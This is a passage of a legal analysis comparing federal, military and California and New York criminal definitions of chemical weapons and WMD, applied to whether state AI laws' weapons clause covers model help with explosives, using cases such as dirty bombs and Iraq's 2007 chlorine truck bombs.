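
### How Congress kept bombs and chemical weapons apart

The amendments to section 2332a are the best evidence of how Congress understood the two categories. The original definition, preserved in the U.S. Code's *Use of weapons of mass destruction* (1994), listed destructive devices, "poison gas", weapons involving a disease organism, and weapons designed to release dangerous radiation. Poison gas was listed separately even though section 921 already covered poison-gas bombs, so Congress apparently wanted to include gas released without a bomb.

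In 1996, Congress replaced "poison gas" with the present wording on toxic or poisonous chemicals and their precursors. The new wording also covers liquids and solids. Congress did not change the item on destructive devices.

Two years later, in the same law that created section 229, Congress excluded chemical weapons "as that term is defined in section 229F" from the offenses in section 2332a and changed that section's heading to "Use of certain weapons of mass destruction". Prosecutors would use section 229 for chemical weapons and section 2332a for other weapons of mass destruction, which still included destructive devices.

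This arrangement makes little sense if ordinary bombs are chemical weapons. The exclusion would then have removed nearly every explosive and incendiary device from section 2332a, and the item on destructive devices would have covered little except large-bore guns. Nobody seems to have understood it that way. Richard Reid, who tried to blow up an airliner in December 2001 with explosives hidden in his shoes, pleaded guilty the next year to attempting to use a WMD, while the exclusion was still in force. The charge required that his bomb not be a chemical weapon, though because of his plea no jury or appeals court had to consider the question.

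Congress removed the exclusion in December 2004, so prosecutors can now charge a nerve-agent attack under either section. The same law extended the domestic offense to attacks on property. The repeal slightly weakens the argument, because the current text allows the categories to overlap, as they do for a poison-gas bomb. But Congress did not redefine either category, and there is no sign that it meant to turn explosives into chemical weapons.

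### The mass-casualty test in surveillance law

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs court orders for spying on foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. Congress added a WMD definition to the act in 2008 so that investigators could obtain orders against people and groups involved in the international spread of these weapons.

FISA's definition, in section 1801(p), begins with any "explosive, incendiary, or poison gas device" that is designed, intended or able to cause a "mass casualty incident". The other items cover toxic chemicals, biological weapons and radiation, and each requires potential harm to a "significant number" of people. FISA does not specify how many people either phrase requires.

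The threshold makes sense for a law on weapons proliferation. If FISA's definition had included the whole category of destructive devices, a foreign dealer in hand grenades would have counted as a WMD proliferator, and the government could have used the special surveillance powers against much of the ordinary arms trade.

The truck bomb easily meets this definition. A single pipe bomb usually would not, although one in a packed train car might. The bomber does not have to intend mass casualties, because the capability to cause them is enough.

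This item and section 921 both group explosives with poison gas, probably because an attacker can put explosives, incendiary material or gas into a bomb or similar device. A lawyer could cite the grouping to argue that the state laws cover explosives. But the list joins its adjectives with "or", which makes them alternatives, and the next item in section 1801(p) deals separately with weapons that harm people through toxic chemicals. Congress would not have needed to name explosive devices if they already counted as chemical.

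Homeland-security law uses the same definition. The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 2018, which gave the Department of Homeland Security an office of that name, defined WMD by reference to FISA, so the term includes large conventional bombs. The office's main statutory mission, however, is to guard only against unauthorized chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, devices and agents.

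### Definitions limited to CBRN

The definition in section 2302 of title 50 comes from a 1996 law on domestic preparedness and the security of weapons materials, particularly in the former Soviet Union. As printed in the U.S. Code, it covers a weapon or device that is intended to kill or seriously injure a significant number of people, or can do so, through the release, dissemination or impact of toxic or poisonous chemicals or their precursors, a disease organism, or radiation or radioactivity. Nuclear weapons fall under the definition because they release radiation, though they also destroy by blast and heat.

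A conventional truck bomb is not a weapon of mass destruction under section 2302, however many people it kills. The definition depends on how a weapon causes harm as well as how many people it can harm, and a conventional bomb can meet only the requirement of scale. The section also defines the former Soviet states and highly enriched uranium, which suggests the dangers Congress had in mind.

Congress enacted this narrower definition in September 1996, five months after it rewrote the chemical item in section 2332a. The same Congress used the same words about toxic chemicals in both definitions but included bombs only in section 2332a. The most natural explanation is that the words about chemicals did not cover explosives, so Congress had to list bombs separately to include them.

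The Defense Department's dictionary of military terms leads to a similar result. *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem* (Franklin, 2019) quotes an entry that limits WMD to CBRN weapons that can cause mass casualties or "a high order of destruction". The entry excludes any separable means of carrying or propelling the weapon, so a missile is not a WMD just because it can carry a nuclear warhead.

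Under the Defense Department's definition, a conventional bomb is not a WMD, even if it destroys a city block. A small chemical weapon may not be a WMD either, because it might be unable to cause mass casualties. Chemical weapons and WMD therefore overlap, but neither category includes all of the other.

The Defense Department's entry resembles the state definitions of catastrophic risk more closely than section 2332a does. Like the weapons clause in those definitions, it combines a CBRN weapon with a separate test of scale. The resemblance has no legal force, since neither legislature referred to the military dictionary. The dictionary standardizes terms for commanders and planners and carries no criminal penalties.

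Franklin, a major in the Maryland Army National Guard, argues that officials cause practical problems by treating WMD, CBRN and CBRNE (which adds explosives to CBRN) as synonyms. Agencies may misunderstand one another when planning for an attack, and the public may misjudge what a unit can handle. For instance, a team with detectors for nerve agents and radiation may have nobody trained to disarm a bomb. His argument concerns emergency response, but it is also a reason not to read explosives into a law that lists only the other four categories.

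### Why the definitions diverged

The oldest official definition was used to divide work between two United Nations commissions. In 1946, the General Assembly asked its new Atomic Energy Commission for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons and other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". The Security Council then set up a separate Commission for Conventional Armaments, which needed to know which weapons were outside its remit.

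In August 1948, the commission on conventional arms defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and future weapons with comparable destructive effects. It classified all other weapons as conventional.

The delegates knew how much destruction conventional weapons could cause. Three years earlier, American incendiary bombing had killed tens of thousands of people in Tokyo in one night. The delegates still left out incendiaries and high explosives, except for any future weapon that might match the listed ones in destructive effect. The 1948 definition therefore classified weapons mainly by type, and its purpose was to exclude ordinary bombs.

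This approach suited arms control. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, forbids states from putting nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" into orbit. If the phrase included every explosive device, the treaty would also ban small conventional weapons in orbit, and its parties have not generally read it that way.

The United States took a different approach in the 1994 crime act. Congress was writing a criminal offense, section 2332a, and put it in the part of the act on the death penalty. The most prominent recent terrorist attack in the country was then the World Trade Center bombing of February 1993, in which a truck bomb killed six people. A definition without explosives would not have covered that kind of attack. Congress borrowed the category of destructive devices, which gave prosecutors a severe charge they could bring regardless of which weapon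 a terrorist chose.

In 1998, the Pentagon also added high explosives to its definition of WMD, bringing it closer to the definition in criminal law. A likely reason is that large vehicle bombs were then a leading terrorist threat to U.S. forces. Two years earlier, a truck bomb had killed 19 American airmen at the Khobar Towers housing complex in Saudi Arabia.

The broader definition was awkward for armed forces that use high explosives every day. Read literally, it could make an American bomber's conventional payload a WMD if the payload was large enough. It also made responsibilities harder to divide. Carus calls the question of what counted as WMD a "thorny definitional problem" with bureaucratic implications. In January 2005, Carus recounts, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld made U.S. Strategic Command the lead command for integrating and synchronizing the department's work on combating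 WMD. If high explosives counted, the command's assignment could extend to truck bombs and perhaps even large roadside bombs in Iraq, which other parts of the military were already dealing with.

In 2009, the department removed high explosives from its definition and returned to covering only CBRN weapons, in line with the 1948 definition and most writing on arms control. Congress did not similarly narrow section 2332a. It had less reason to, because prosecutors benefit from a broad offense, while a military command needs to know the limits of its responsibilities.

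### Fentanyl and a change of label

On December 15, 2025, President Donald Trump designated "illicit fentanyl and its core precursor chemicals" as WMD in Executive Order 14367, printed in the Federal Register as *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025). Fentanyl, which is not ordinarily a weapon, is a powerful synthetic opioid that doctors use for pain and drug traffickers sell illegally.

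Officials had for years considered treating fentanyl as a WMD. The Congressional Research Service's *Illicit Fentanyl and Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes a February 2019 memorandum in which a senior Department of Homeland Security official proposed using the department's counter-WMD authorities against fentanyl. It also notes that the Homeland Security Act had no provision for classifying the drug as a WMD. Agencies including the Drug Enforcement Administration told the first Trump administration that they already had adequate tools, according to Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?*. The second Trump administration almost announced a designation in spring 2025 but delayed it after more internal discussion.

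The order defines illicit fentanyl as fentanyl that someone makes, distributes or dispenses in violation of the Controlled Substances Act, or possesses with intent to do so. The statutory definitions of WMD instead depend on whether something is a weapon or device and on what its maker intends or what it can do. A dealer's supply is therefore a WMD under the order even if the dealer doesn't intend to kill anyone.

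Most of the order instructs federal agencies. It directs the Attorney General to pursue trafficking cases, with criminal charges and longer sentences where appropriate. The Secretary of War must update directives on domestic chemical incidents to include fentanyl, and the Secretary of Homeland Security must use intelligence on WMD threats to identify smuggling networks. The order does not mention section 2332a. Agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law". The Marshall Project (2025) observed that, on paper, the order created no new laws on drug use or trade and provided no new funding.

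A president cannot amend a criminal statute by executive order, so to convict a fentanyl dealer under section 2332a, prosecutors would still have to prove that he used, threatened, attempted or conspired to use a weapon that meets the statutory definition. The most relevant part of that definition covers weapons designed or intended to kill or seriously injure through toxic chemicals. Fentanyl is toxic enough, but a dealer usually intends to make money, and being careless about overdoses is not the same as designing a weapon or intending it to kill or injure.

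A private attacker in the United States who released fentanyl into a crowded room to kill people could face a WMD charge even without the executive order. PolitiFact cites the Moscow theater siege of October 2002, when Russian forces used a gas believed to be related to fentanyl against Chechen hostage-takers, and more than 100 captors and hostages died. The defense analyst Mark Cancian told PolitiFact that treating fentanyl as a weapon was "certainly not what Congress intended", because legislators were thinking of groups such as al-Qaida.

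The lack of a common definition may also affect military help for law enforcement. The order calls for the Secretary of War and the Attorney General to decide whether fentanyl justifies military support under section 282 of title 10, which deals with emergencies involving WMD. Section 282 does not define WMD, but the legal publication Lawfare argues that the section's reference to section 2332a suggests that 2332a's definition applies. If so, the designation does not settle whether the support is lawful, because fentanyl would still have to meet the statute's terms. Lawfare attributes the wider confusion to decades of ad hoc legislation, under which one substance may be a WMD for some purposes and not for others.

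Brookings argues that the order's designation increases the legal risk to traffickers and now allows the administration to bring WMD terrorism charges against members of two Mexican cartels. The second claim overstates the order's effect, since prosecutors can bring only charges that Congress has authorized. Brookings also wrongly describes the penalties under section 2332a as ranging from life imprisonment to death, when the statute permits a prison term of any number of years. It raises a more practical concern that governments could weaken controls on real CBRN weapons if they apply the WMD label to one dangerous drug after another.

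Some prosecutors have since put more effort into fentanyl cases, though not necessarily because of the order. In WHYY's *Delaware authorities intensify crackdown on fentanyl dealers*, Ben Wallace, the U.S. attorney for Delaware, said his office was taking small cases it had previously lacked the capacity to handle. He described this as part of a nationwide focus on the drug. His office had increased its cooperation with state prosecutors before the designation. Prosecutors can shift their time to fentanyl cases without calling the drug a WMD.

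The order's opening line comes closer to the language of the state AI laws by calling illicit fentanyl "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic". But this is a comparison in a statement of policy, and the order does not define "chemical weapon". If a frontier model helped someone plan to poison a crowd with fentanyl, the weapons clause could apply because the attacker was using a toxic chemical to kill. The president's designation would not turn the model's help with an ordinary drug sale into help with a chemical weapon.

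## How California and New York define these weapons in their criminal law

A state judge interpreting the weapons clause would probably look at the state's own criminal code before the federal one. California's Penal Code and New York's Penal Law both define weapons of this kind, and both cover most bombs and firebombs in separate sections. Neither AI law refers to these definitions in its weapons clause, and each definition applies only to its own article or to other listed sections. A court could still consult them as evidence of how each legislature has used the word "chemical", under the general rule that related statutes should be read together.

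### California's weapons of mass destruction

Section 11417 of the Penal Code defines WMD for California's main law on terrorist weapons. The legislature last amended the section in September 2002, according to Justia's *The Hertzberg-Alarcon California Prevention of Terrorism Act* (2023), and the January 2026 text on the legal website FindLaw is the same. The definition includes:

- chemical warfare agents;
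- weaponized or restricted biological agents;
- nuclear and radiological agents;
- the intentional release of industrial agents as a weapon;
- an aircraft, vessel or vehicle that someone uses as a "destructive weapon".

California defines chemical warfare agents with a list, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention uses a general test. The list names nerve agents such as sarin, choking agents such as phosgene, blood agents such as hydrogen cyanide, blister agents such as the mustards, and the incapacitating agent BZ. It also covers any "analog" of these and is expressly not exhaustive, so a prosecutor could argue that it covers a new nerve agent. Arguing that it covers a high explosive would be much harder, because every listed agent works by poisoning or drugging the victim.

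The listed agents must also be "weaponized", meaning prepared for dissemination by "explosive, thermal, pneumatic, or mechanical means". Explosives appear here only as a way to spread an agent. They have a similar role in the definition of nuclear and radiological agents, which covers an improvised explosive device designed to cause a nuclear yield, an explosive device that spreads radioactive material, and an act or container designed to release such material without an explosion. A conventional explosive charge alone does not meet any of these descriptions.

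The provision in section 11417 most likely to cover explosives is the one on industrial agents. It applies when a person intentionally releases a dangerous chemical or hazardous material that industry or commerce generally uses, intends to cause harm, and puts people or animals at risk of serious injury, illness or death, or endangers the environment. A person who opens a stolen cylinder of chlorine in a crowd to cause harm has therefore used a WMD, even if everyone escapes unharmed.

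Gasoline and commercial blasting explosives are also hazardous materials with industrial uses, and a bomber intends harm. The section's exemption for the lawful use of chemicals in "mineral extraction" makes sense even if the legislature didn't have blasting in mind, because mines also use poisons, such as cyanide to extract gold. The word "release" is a bigger obstacle to applying the section to bombs. The chlorine thief lets out a substance that then injures people, whereas a bomber detonates a substance and injures them by blast. An arsonist who pours out gasoline comes closer, since he releases the liquid before lighting it, but the fire causes most of the harm.

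The vehicle provision directly covers some bombings. An aircraft, vessel or vehicle is a WMD if someone uses it intending to cause widespread death or great bodily injury through "a fire or explosion or the release of a chemical, biological, or radioactive agent". The attacks of September 11, 2001, fit this description. The road vehicles covered are those on a list in the Vehicle Code, mainly large trucks, buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials.

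California could therefore treat the truck bomber's truck as a WMD if it was large enough, but the same explosive in a suitcase would not qualify under this provision. The provision does not make the truck a chemical weapon, because it lists "a fire or explosion" as an alternative to the release of a chemical agent. The legislature would not have needed to mention explosions if it thought that every explosion released a chemical agent in the relevant sense.

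### California's destructive devices

Most bombs fall under section 16460 of the Penal Code, which defines "destructive device" for a separate set of weapons crimes. As printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, it covers bombs, grenades, explosive missiles, certain rockets and most weapons above .60 caliber. It also covers a breakable container of flammable liquid with a wick, such as a Molotov cocktail, and a sealed device built to explode "by a chemical reaction".

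The legislature called the weapons in this section destructive devices and did not mention WMD or chemical warfare agents there. The section's first item covers projectiles containing "any explosive or incendiary material or any other chemical substance", and the word "other" correctly implies that explosives and incendiaries are chemical substances. A lawyer could quote that wording to argue that the weapons clause includes explosives, but it also shows that California's lawmakers knew bombs work by chemical reactions and still put them in a different legal category.

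The categories can overlap. An ordinary grenade is only a destructive device, but a projectile filled with nerve agent is also a WMD because it contains a "chemical substance".

California distinguishes bombs from WMD even in its hoax laws. Planting a fake bomb can be a felony without proof that anyone was afraid, while planting a fake WMD is a felony only if it puts someone in "sustained fear". In *People v. Turnage* (2012), a man serving 25 years to life under the state's three-strikes law, partly because of a fake bomb, argued that this difference denied him equal protection. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court of California reversed. The case shows that the state can define separate crimes for bombs and WMD, with different elements, though it is modest evidence about real weapons because it concerned punishments for hoaxes.

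### New York's "chemical weapon"

New York's definition follows the Convention much more closely. Section 490.05 of the Penal Law, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2026, is part of the state's article on terrorism. It defines "toxic chemical" using the treaty's test, "chemical action on life processes", but replaces "temporary incapacitation" with "serious physical injury". A chemical that only disables people for a few minutes might therefore be toxic under the treaty but not in New York. Neither test covers a bomb that kills by blast.

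New York's definition of "chemical weapon" has the same three parts as the Convention's (toxic chemicals, munitions and equipment) and adds a fourth, which covers any device designed to release radiation or radioactivity at a level dangerous to human life. A device that scatters radioactive dust is therefore a "chemical weapon" in New York criminal law. A judge would be unlikely to apply this definition unchanged to the RAISE Act, because the Act's weapons clause lists radiological weapons separately and the word "radiological" would become largely redundant. New York's legislature was willing to extend the term "chemical weapon" well beyond chemistry, but it did so in express words and did not add explosives.

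New York's text on equipment does not specify which munitions it means, whereas the Convention covers only equipment for use with munitions that work by toxicity. Read literally, New York's text would make a launcher for ordinary grenades a chemical weapon, even though the grenades would not be chemical weapons. A court would almost certainly avoid this result by limiting the text to equipment for toxic munitions, as the Convention does.

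New York law also allows a version of the literal argument about poisonous explosives under the federal statute, section 229F. Any toxic chemical meets the definition, and a separate section exempts permitted purposes. In the New York State Senate's published text, the military exemption covers only purposes "of the United States", so a private bomber cannot use it. The exemption also joins its two conditions with "or", as section 229F does, apparently by mistake. This suggests that New York's drafters copied the federal statute rather than the treaty.

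The argument would not help a prosecutor much in the most serious cases. The first-degree crime, whose text appears in Justia's *Criminal Use of a Chemical Weapon or Biological Weapon* (2022), applies only to "select" agents, meaning those that state health regulations identify. A bomber whose explosive was poisonous would not be guilty of this crime unless the regulations listed that explosive. For a chemical attack, the prosecutor must also prove either that the attacker had a terrorist purpose and killed or seriously injured someone, or that the attacker intended to kill or seriously injure more than two people and did so.

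"Biological weapon" has a broader definition, covering any biological agent, toxin, vector or delivery system. It includes agents that cause disease in plants, spoil food or water, damage equipment or harm the environment, even if they are not dangerous to people. An ordinary explosive does not qualify because the definition covers only organisms, their products and ways of delivering them.

### Explosives and firebombs in New York

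New York criminalizes bomb possession in article 265 of the Penal Law, which covers firearms and other dangerous weapons. Under section 265.02, possessing an "explosive or incendiary bomb" is criminal possession of a weapon in the third degree. The New York State Senate's *Criminal possession of a weapon in the third degree* lists such bombs in the same item as silencers and machine guns. The offense is a class D felony, while third-degree possession of a chemical or biological weapon is a class C felony, one level more serious.

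In New York, possessing an explosive substance can carry a higher penalty if the person intends to use it unlawfully against another person or that person's property. This is first-degree weapon possession, a class B felony. The offense depends on the purpose for which someone holds a substance, much like the Convention's general purpose criterion for toxic chemicals, but New York still classifies it as a weapons offense.

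Article 490 does cover bombings through the crime of terrorism, which consists of committing one of a list of serious offenses, including murder, to intimidate civilians or influence the government. The article also lists "lethal substances" and "explosives" as separate kinds of material support for terrorists. A jury could therefore convict the truck bomber of murder, terrorism and a weapons offense without finding that he had used a chemical weapon.

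### Using the criminal definitions for the AI laws

Both codes support treating bombs and chemical weapons as different things, but neither has a definition that can be applied directly to the weapons clause. California's list of agents and New York's general test could lead to different results for an obscure poison, although the two AI laws use the same words. A court might prefer to give those words the same meaning in both states, especially since New York's legislature followed California's text.

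The criminal definitions also contain conditions that suit a prosecution better than a risk framework. California's provision on industrial agents depends on the attacker's intent. A developer testing a model before release can't examine that intent, because there is no attacker yet and a range of people might ask the model for help. New York's list of select agents also suits a risk framework poorly, because regulators chose it to determine who deserves the heaviest punishment. A developer that tested only for those agents could miss a new poison that plainly meets the state's toxicity test.

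A court could reasonably borrow the distinction between poisoning and blast without these conditions, because that distinction does not depend on the defendant's guilt or on how severely the state wants to punish him. Borrowing California's rule on large trucks would be less reasonable, since a truck full of conventional explosives can be a WMD in California without being any of the four kinds of weapon that SB 53 lists.

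### Other states

Carus's 2012 paper on federal definitions also includes definitions of WMD from state codes. Some states follow the federal criminal definition and count ordinary bombs as WMD, while others limit the term to CBRN weapons. The table gives examples, including laws that use a term other than WMD.

| State | Term | Ordinary bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Weapon of mass destruction | Included, beside biological, chemical and nuclear agents |
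| North Carolina | Weapon of mass death and destruction | Included |
| North Carolina | Nuclear, biological, or chemical weapon of mass destruction | Not included |
| Florida | Weapon of mass destruction | Not included |
| Nevada | Weapon of mass destruction | Included only if they meet a test of scale |
| Ohio | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or explosive device | Named separately |

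Ohio's law is the closest in wording to the AI laws. Ohio Revised Code's *Criminal use of chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon or explosive device* (2006) covers anyone who recklessly uses one of these weapons and creates a risk of death or serious physical harm. A companion section on possession has the same list. Ohio's legislature evidently did not think the four CBRN adjectives covered explosive devices, since it named the devices as well. The California and New York AI laws, written about two decades later, use the same adjectives but do not add explosive devices. Ohio's choice does not bind courts in either state.

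North Carolina makes a similar distinction with two separate terms. Its "weapons of mass death and destruction" include bombs, grenades, machine guns and short-barreled shotguns. A separate article covers "nuclear, biological, or chemical" weapons of mass destruction, which cause harm through radiation, disease or toxic chemicals. A state can therefore use the words "mass destruction" for conventional weapons and still reserve "chemical" for poisons.

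According to Counsel Stack's *"Weapon of mass destruction" defined*, Nevada's definition covers any weapon designed or intended to put "a large number of persons" at great risk of death or serious injury, regardless of how the weapon works. That would include the truck bomb but not a pipe bomb meant for one victim. The AI laws have a similar casualty threshold, but it is only one of several requirements.

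Carus's survey needs some updating. Nevada's 2026 definition matches the one he quoted, but Justia's *2025 Vermont Statutes* (2025) includes a provision missing from his quotation of Vermont's law. In language close to California's, it covers dangerous industrial chemicals that someone knowingly and intentionally uses to cause harm. Counting WMD definitions can also leave out states that use other terms for the same weapons. The Intercept's list of state terrorism laws (2019) describes an Alaska statute against sending or threatening to use bacteriological, biological, chemical or radiological weapons. New York's article 490 likewise defines chemical and biological weapons without defining WMD.

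## Weapons that combine explosives with toxic, biological, radioactive or nuclear material

State and federal criminal codes mostly separate ordinary bombs from CBRN weapons, but a single weapon can be both. Such a weapon might use explosives to scatter radioactive dust, burst a container of poison gas or start a nuclear reaction. The ordinary meaning of the weapons clause can then cover AI help with the explosives, without any need to argue that explosives are "chemical".

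### Biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in federal law

The federal crime of possessing a biological weapon depends on purpose, much as the chemical weapons crime does. Section 175 of title 18, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), forbids anyone to develop, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". In the current U.S. Code, that phrase includes any purpose other than disease prevention, protection, genuine research or other peaceful activity. Congress last amended the section in 2002.

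Section 178, which follows *Seizure, forfeiture, and destruction* in the U.S. Code, defines a biological agent as a microorganism or infectious substance, or a component of one, that can cause disease or death in a living thing, spoil food or equipment, or harm the environment. It defines a toxin as a poison from a living organism, or a synthetic version of such a poison. The OPCW treats toxins such as ricin as both chemical and biological weapons when someone uses them unlawfully.

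A delivery system includes any device "specifically designed to deliver or disseminate" an agent, toxin or vector. An explosive charge designed to spread a disease organism is therefore a delivery system, and possessing it for use as a weapon is a crime even if the possessor never obtains the organism.

Radiological weapons have no single definition. Section 832, in the U.S. Code's *Explosives and Other Dangerous Articles* (2022), allows a life sentence for possessing a "radiological weapon" but doesn't define the term. The best guide is section 2332h, the U.S. Code's *Radiological dispersal devices*. It covers any weapon "designed or intended" to release radiation at a level dangerous to human life, and any "device or other object" that can endanger life by releasing radiation and is designed or intended to do so. The minimum sentence under section 2332h is 25 years. Congress has not amended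 the section since enacting it in 2004.

A radiological weapon does not need explosives. The radiation item in section 2332a, the WMD statute, is narrower than section 2332h because it covers only weapons "designed" to release dangerous radiation. A hospital's radiation source, for example, fits section 2332a poorly because its maker designed it to treat cancer. A thief who means to harm people with it could still violate section 2332h, because the source is capable of endangering life and he intends it to.

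Section 832 defines a nuclear weapon as any weapon that "contains or uses nuclear material". Nuclear material means plutonium, enriched uranium, uranium-233 or natural uranium that is no longer in the form of ore. This definition does not require a nuclear yield, which is the energy released by splitting or fusing atoms. A bomb that merely scatters plutonium would therefore be a nuclear weapon under section 832, although most people would call it radiological. (The section also points to the wrong subsection for the meaning of "nuclear material", because Congress renumbered the definitions in 2015 and did not correct the reference.)

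Section 2332i, added in 2015 to cover nuclear terrorism, is closer to ordinary usage. FindLaw's copy of the section distinguishes a "nuclear explosive device" from a device that disperses radioactive material or emits radiation. Whether a weapon is called nuclear or radiological makes no difference under the state AI laws, because their weapons clause lists both.

### A bomb that scatters radioactive material

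A device that uses conventional explosives to spread radioactive material is often called a dirty bomb. In 1996 findings printed in the U.S. Code's *Explosives and Other Dangerous Articles*, Congress said that nuclear materials, including reactor byproducts, could be used in dispersal devices that cause serious injury and substantial damage to property and the environment. Hazardous material that could not be used in a nuclear weapon was easier to obtain, and Congress thought that no federal criminal law dealt with it adequately.

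A dirty bomb is a radiological weapon because its builder designed it to release radiation. The weapons clause requires the model to have helped with a listed weapon and the deaths to arise from the incident, but neither state's text requires the radioactive material itself to cause the deaths. If the blast killed 55 people and the dust injured nobody, the attack could still meet the threshold. Contamination might also meet the alternative threshold for property damage.

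An attacker might already have the radioactive material and ask a model only about the explosive charge that will spread it. Expert-level advice on the charge is assistance in the weapon's "creation", because the charge is part of the weapon, and also in its "release", because the charge scatters the material, though either would be enough.

The answer is less certain if he never mentions the radioactive material. Federal laws on helping others with such weapons generally require the helper to act knowingly. Section 832, for example, punishes someone who "knowingly provides" material support to a terrorist power's nuclear weapons program. The weapons clause doesn't include the word "knowingly", presumably because the helper is a model, and courts have no settled way of deciding what a model knows.

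"Assistance in the creation" of a radiological weapon is better read to include a model's advice about an ordinary bomb if the attacker was already planning a radiological weapon and the advice contributed to it. A developer could reasonably argue that the phrase covers only help directed at that kind of weapon, but an attacker could then take the model's help outside the law by not mentioning his plan. His silence affects a different element, which is whether the developer could have foreseen the risk.

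The user's plans when he asked the model for help also matter. If he wanted only an ordinary bomb and came across radioactive material months later, the model helped create a bomb that he later converted. It would be hard to call the model's earlier advice assistance with a radiological weapon.

A developer's tests before release cannot determine what a future user is hiding. A company that excludes ordinary explosives from its framework should still consider whether its model's help with them would materially increase the risk of a dirty bomb. It may reasonably conclude that the increase is small, because obtaining and handling radioactive material is a separate obstacle.

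A bomb might also release radiation by accident, for example by damaging a radiotherapy machine in a hospital. Such a bomb is not a radiological weapon, because nobody designed or intended it to release radiation. If the bomber chose the location because of the machine, the words "other object" in section 2332h might apply, and the case would be more like an attack on an industrial facility.

### The chlorine truck bombs in Iraq

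In early 2007, insurgents in Iraq attacked police, soldiers and civilians with trucks carrying explosives and chlorine. The explosions caused most of the reported deaths, and the gas caused most of the reported injuries.

The attack at Taji, north of Baghdad, on February 20 is a clear example. Johnston's Archive's *Database of terrorist attacks and related events* and Iraq Body Count's *Nine in chemical truck explosion, Taji* both count nine deaths. The database attributes most or all of the deaths to the explosion, and most of the other injuries to chlorine fumes, which spread to nearby homes and schools.

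Three more trucks exploded on March 16 near Ramadi and Fallujah. According to the U.S. Defense Department's *Scores of Iraqi Civilians Injured in Terrorist Chlorine Gas Attack* (2007), police reported that one blast killed two policemen. *Chlorine Gas Attacks in Iraq Injure 350* (2007) reports at least two deaths, while RFE/RL's *Bombers In Iraq Conduct Chlorine Gas Attacks* (2007) reports as many as eight. The U.S. Army's *Chlorine Gas, Child-Borne Bombs Show Enemy's Barbarity* describes another attack on March 28.

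| Attack in 2007 | Deaths | People injured or treated | Reported effect of the blast and the gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taji, February 20 | 9 | About 150 | Blast caused most or all deaths; gas caused most other injuries |
| Three sites near Ramadi and Fallujah, March 16 | From 2 to 8, depending on the report | About 350 civilians and 6 coalition troops | Blast killed two policemen; the people treated had been exposed to chlorine |
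| Fallujah, March 28 | Army report gives injuries only | 57 Iraqis and 14 U.S. troops | Army report does not separate them |

These figures are approximate because they come largely from military statements and early press reports, but the general pattern is consistent. One could object that the trucks should not be called chemical weapons if the explosives did most of the killing.

The legal definitions depend on a weapon's purpose, so a chemical weapon that works badly still counts as one. Someone who loads chlorine beside explosives to gas a crowd has built a device to harm people through the chlorine's toxicity, even if the blast is deadlier. That person has no permitted purpose for the chlorine, and the device also fits the chemical item in section 2332a. Major General Michael Barbero of the Joint Staff took the same view in the U.S. Army report, calling the chlorine "a poison gas being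 used on the Iraqi people".

Whether an attack uses a chemical weapon depends heavily on the attacker's purpose, as early accounts of the Taji attack show. Some stated that the truck had struck a roadside bomb, although Johnston's Archive concludes that the bomb was on board. Suppose those accounts had been right and the bomber had not known that the truck carried chlorine. The same gas would have reached the same homes, but no one would have used a chemical weapon, because the bomber would have attacked the truck with an explosive and released the chlorine by accident.

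If a frontier model had helped with only the explosives in one of these trucks, the weapons clause would probably apply, because the explosion was the means of releasing the gas. An attacker who obtains a finished industrial chemical may need expert help only with the explosives. If the clause covered only help with the toxic chemical, the word "release" would add very little. Advice on an explosive charge for spreading a biological agent would be covered for the same reason, and the federal definition of a delivery system supports that conclusion.

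Not all of the attacks would have met the threshold of more than 50 deaths and serious injuries. At Taji, about 60 people stayed in hospital at least overnight, which passes the threshold if every such stay counts as a serious injury, but might not if many of those patients were there only for observation. In June 2007, a car bomb outside a U.S. base in Diyala released chlorine that sickened at least 62 soldiers but seriously injured none of them, so that attack would fall short. The three attacks on March 16 happened at separate places, so a court might treat them as three incidents. A developer assessing a model in advance must instead consider how many people an attack could foreseeably harm.

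### An attack on a chemical plant

An attacker could also use explosives to release toxic chemicals already on site, for example by breaking open a factory's storage tank so that the contents poison people nearby.

The contents of the operator's tank are not a chemical weapon while they serve an industrial purpose. But under the general purpose criterion, they become one when an attacker bursts the tank to gas the neighbouring town, even though he never owned or moved them. The OPCW's examples of chemical weapons include items with peaceful civilian uses "when used or intended for chemical weapons use".

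An explosive charge designed to breach a tank of poison might also be a chemical weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers devices specifically designed to do harm through the toxicity of chemicals that "would be released as a result of the employment of such munitions and devices". This wording, from the OPCW's text, does not expressly require the chemical to be inside the device. An ordinary artillery shell aimed at the same tank would not qualify, because its maker designed it to do harm by blast and fragments.

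In this case, help with the explosives is best described as assistance in "release", because the factory has already made the chemical and the attacker only has to let it out. A model that gave him expert-level help in releasing it would have helped with the central act of a chemical attack.

A developer could use California Penal Code section 11416 to argue against this conclusion. In that section, the legislature said it wanted to punish the possession and use of chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapons, "as well as" the intentional use of industrial or commercial chemicals as weapons. The developer could argue that the legislature therefore considered industrial chemicals separate from chemical weapons. SB 53 lists the four kinds of weapon but does not mention industrial or commercial chemicals used as weapons.

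A more convincing explanation for the extra words is that the legislature wanted to punish mere possession of war gases but couldn't sensibly do the same for industrial chemicals, which businesses need every day. It therefore had to identify the misuse of those chemicals separately. The finding also describes industrial chemicals as "weapons" once someone turns them against people, and in ordinary English a chemical used as a weapon is a chemical weapon. The argument is weaker still in New York, whose criminal definition follows the Convention.

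The answer changes with the attacker's purpose:

- If he wants to poison the town, the release is the point of the attack and the weapons clause applies.
- If he wants only to stop the factory's production, and gas escapes as a side effect, he has not used a chemical weapon. This is probably true even if he expected a leak, although he could be guilty of murder if people die.
- If the tank holds fuel and he wants to burn the surrounding buildings, he is relying on fire, and the attack is incendiary.
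- If he wants both to destroy the factory and to poison its neighbours, the second aim is probably enough, because the toxicity is still part of his plan.

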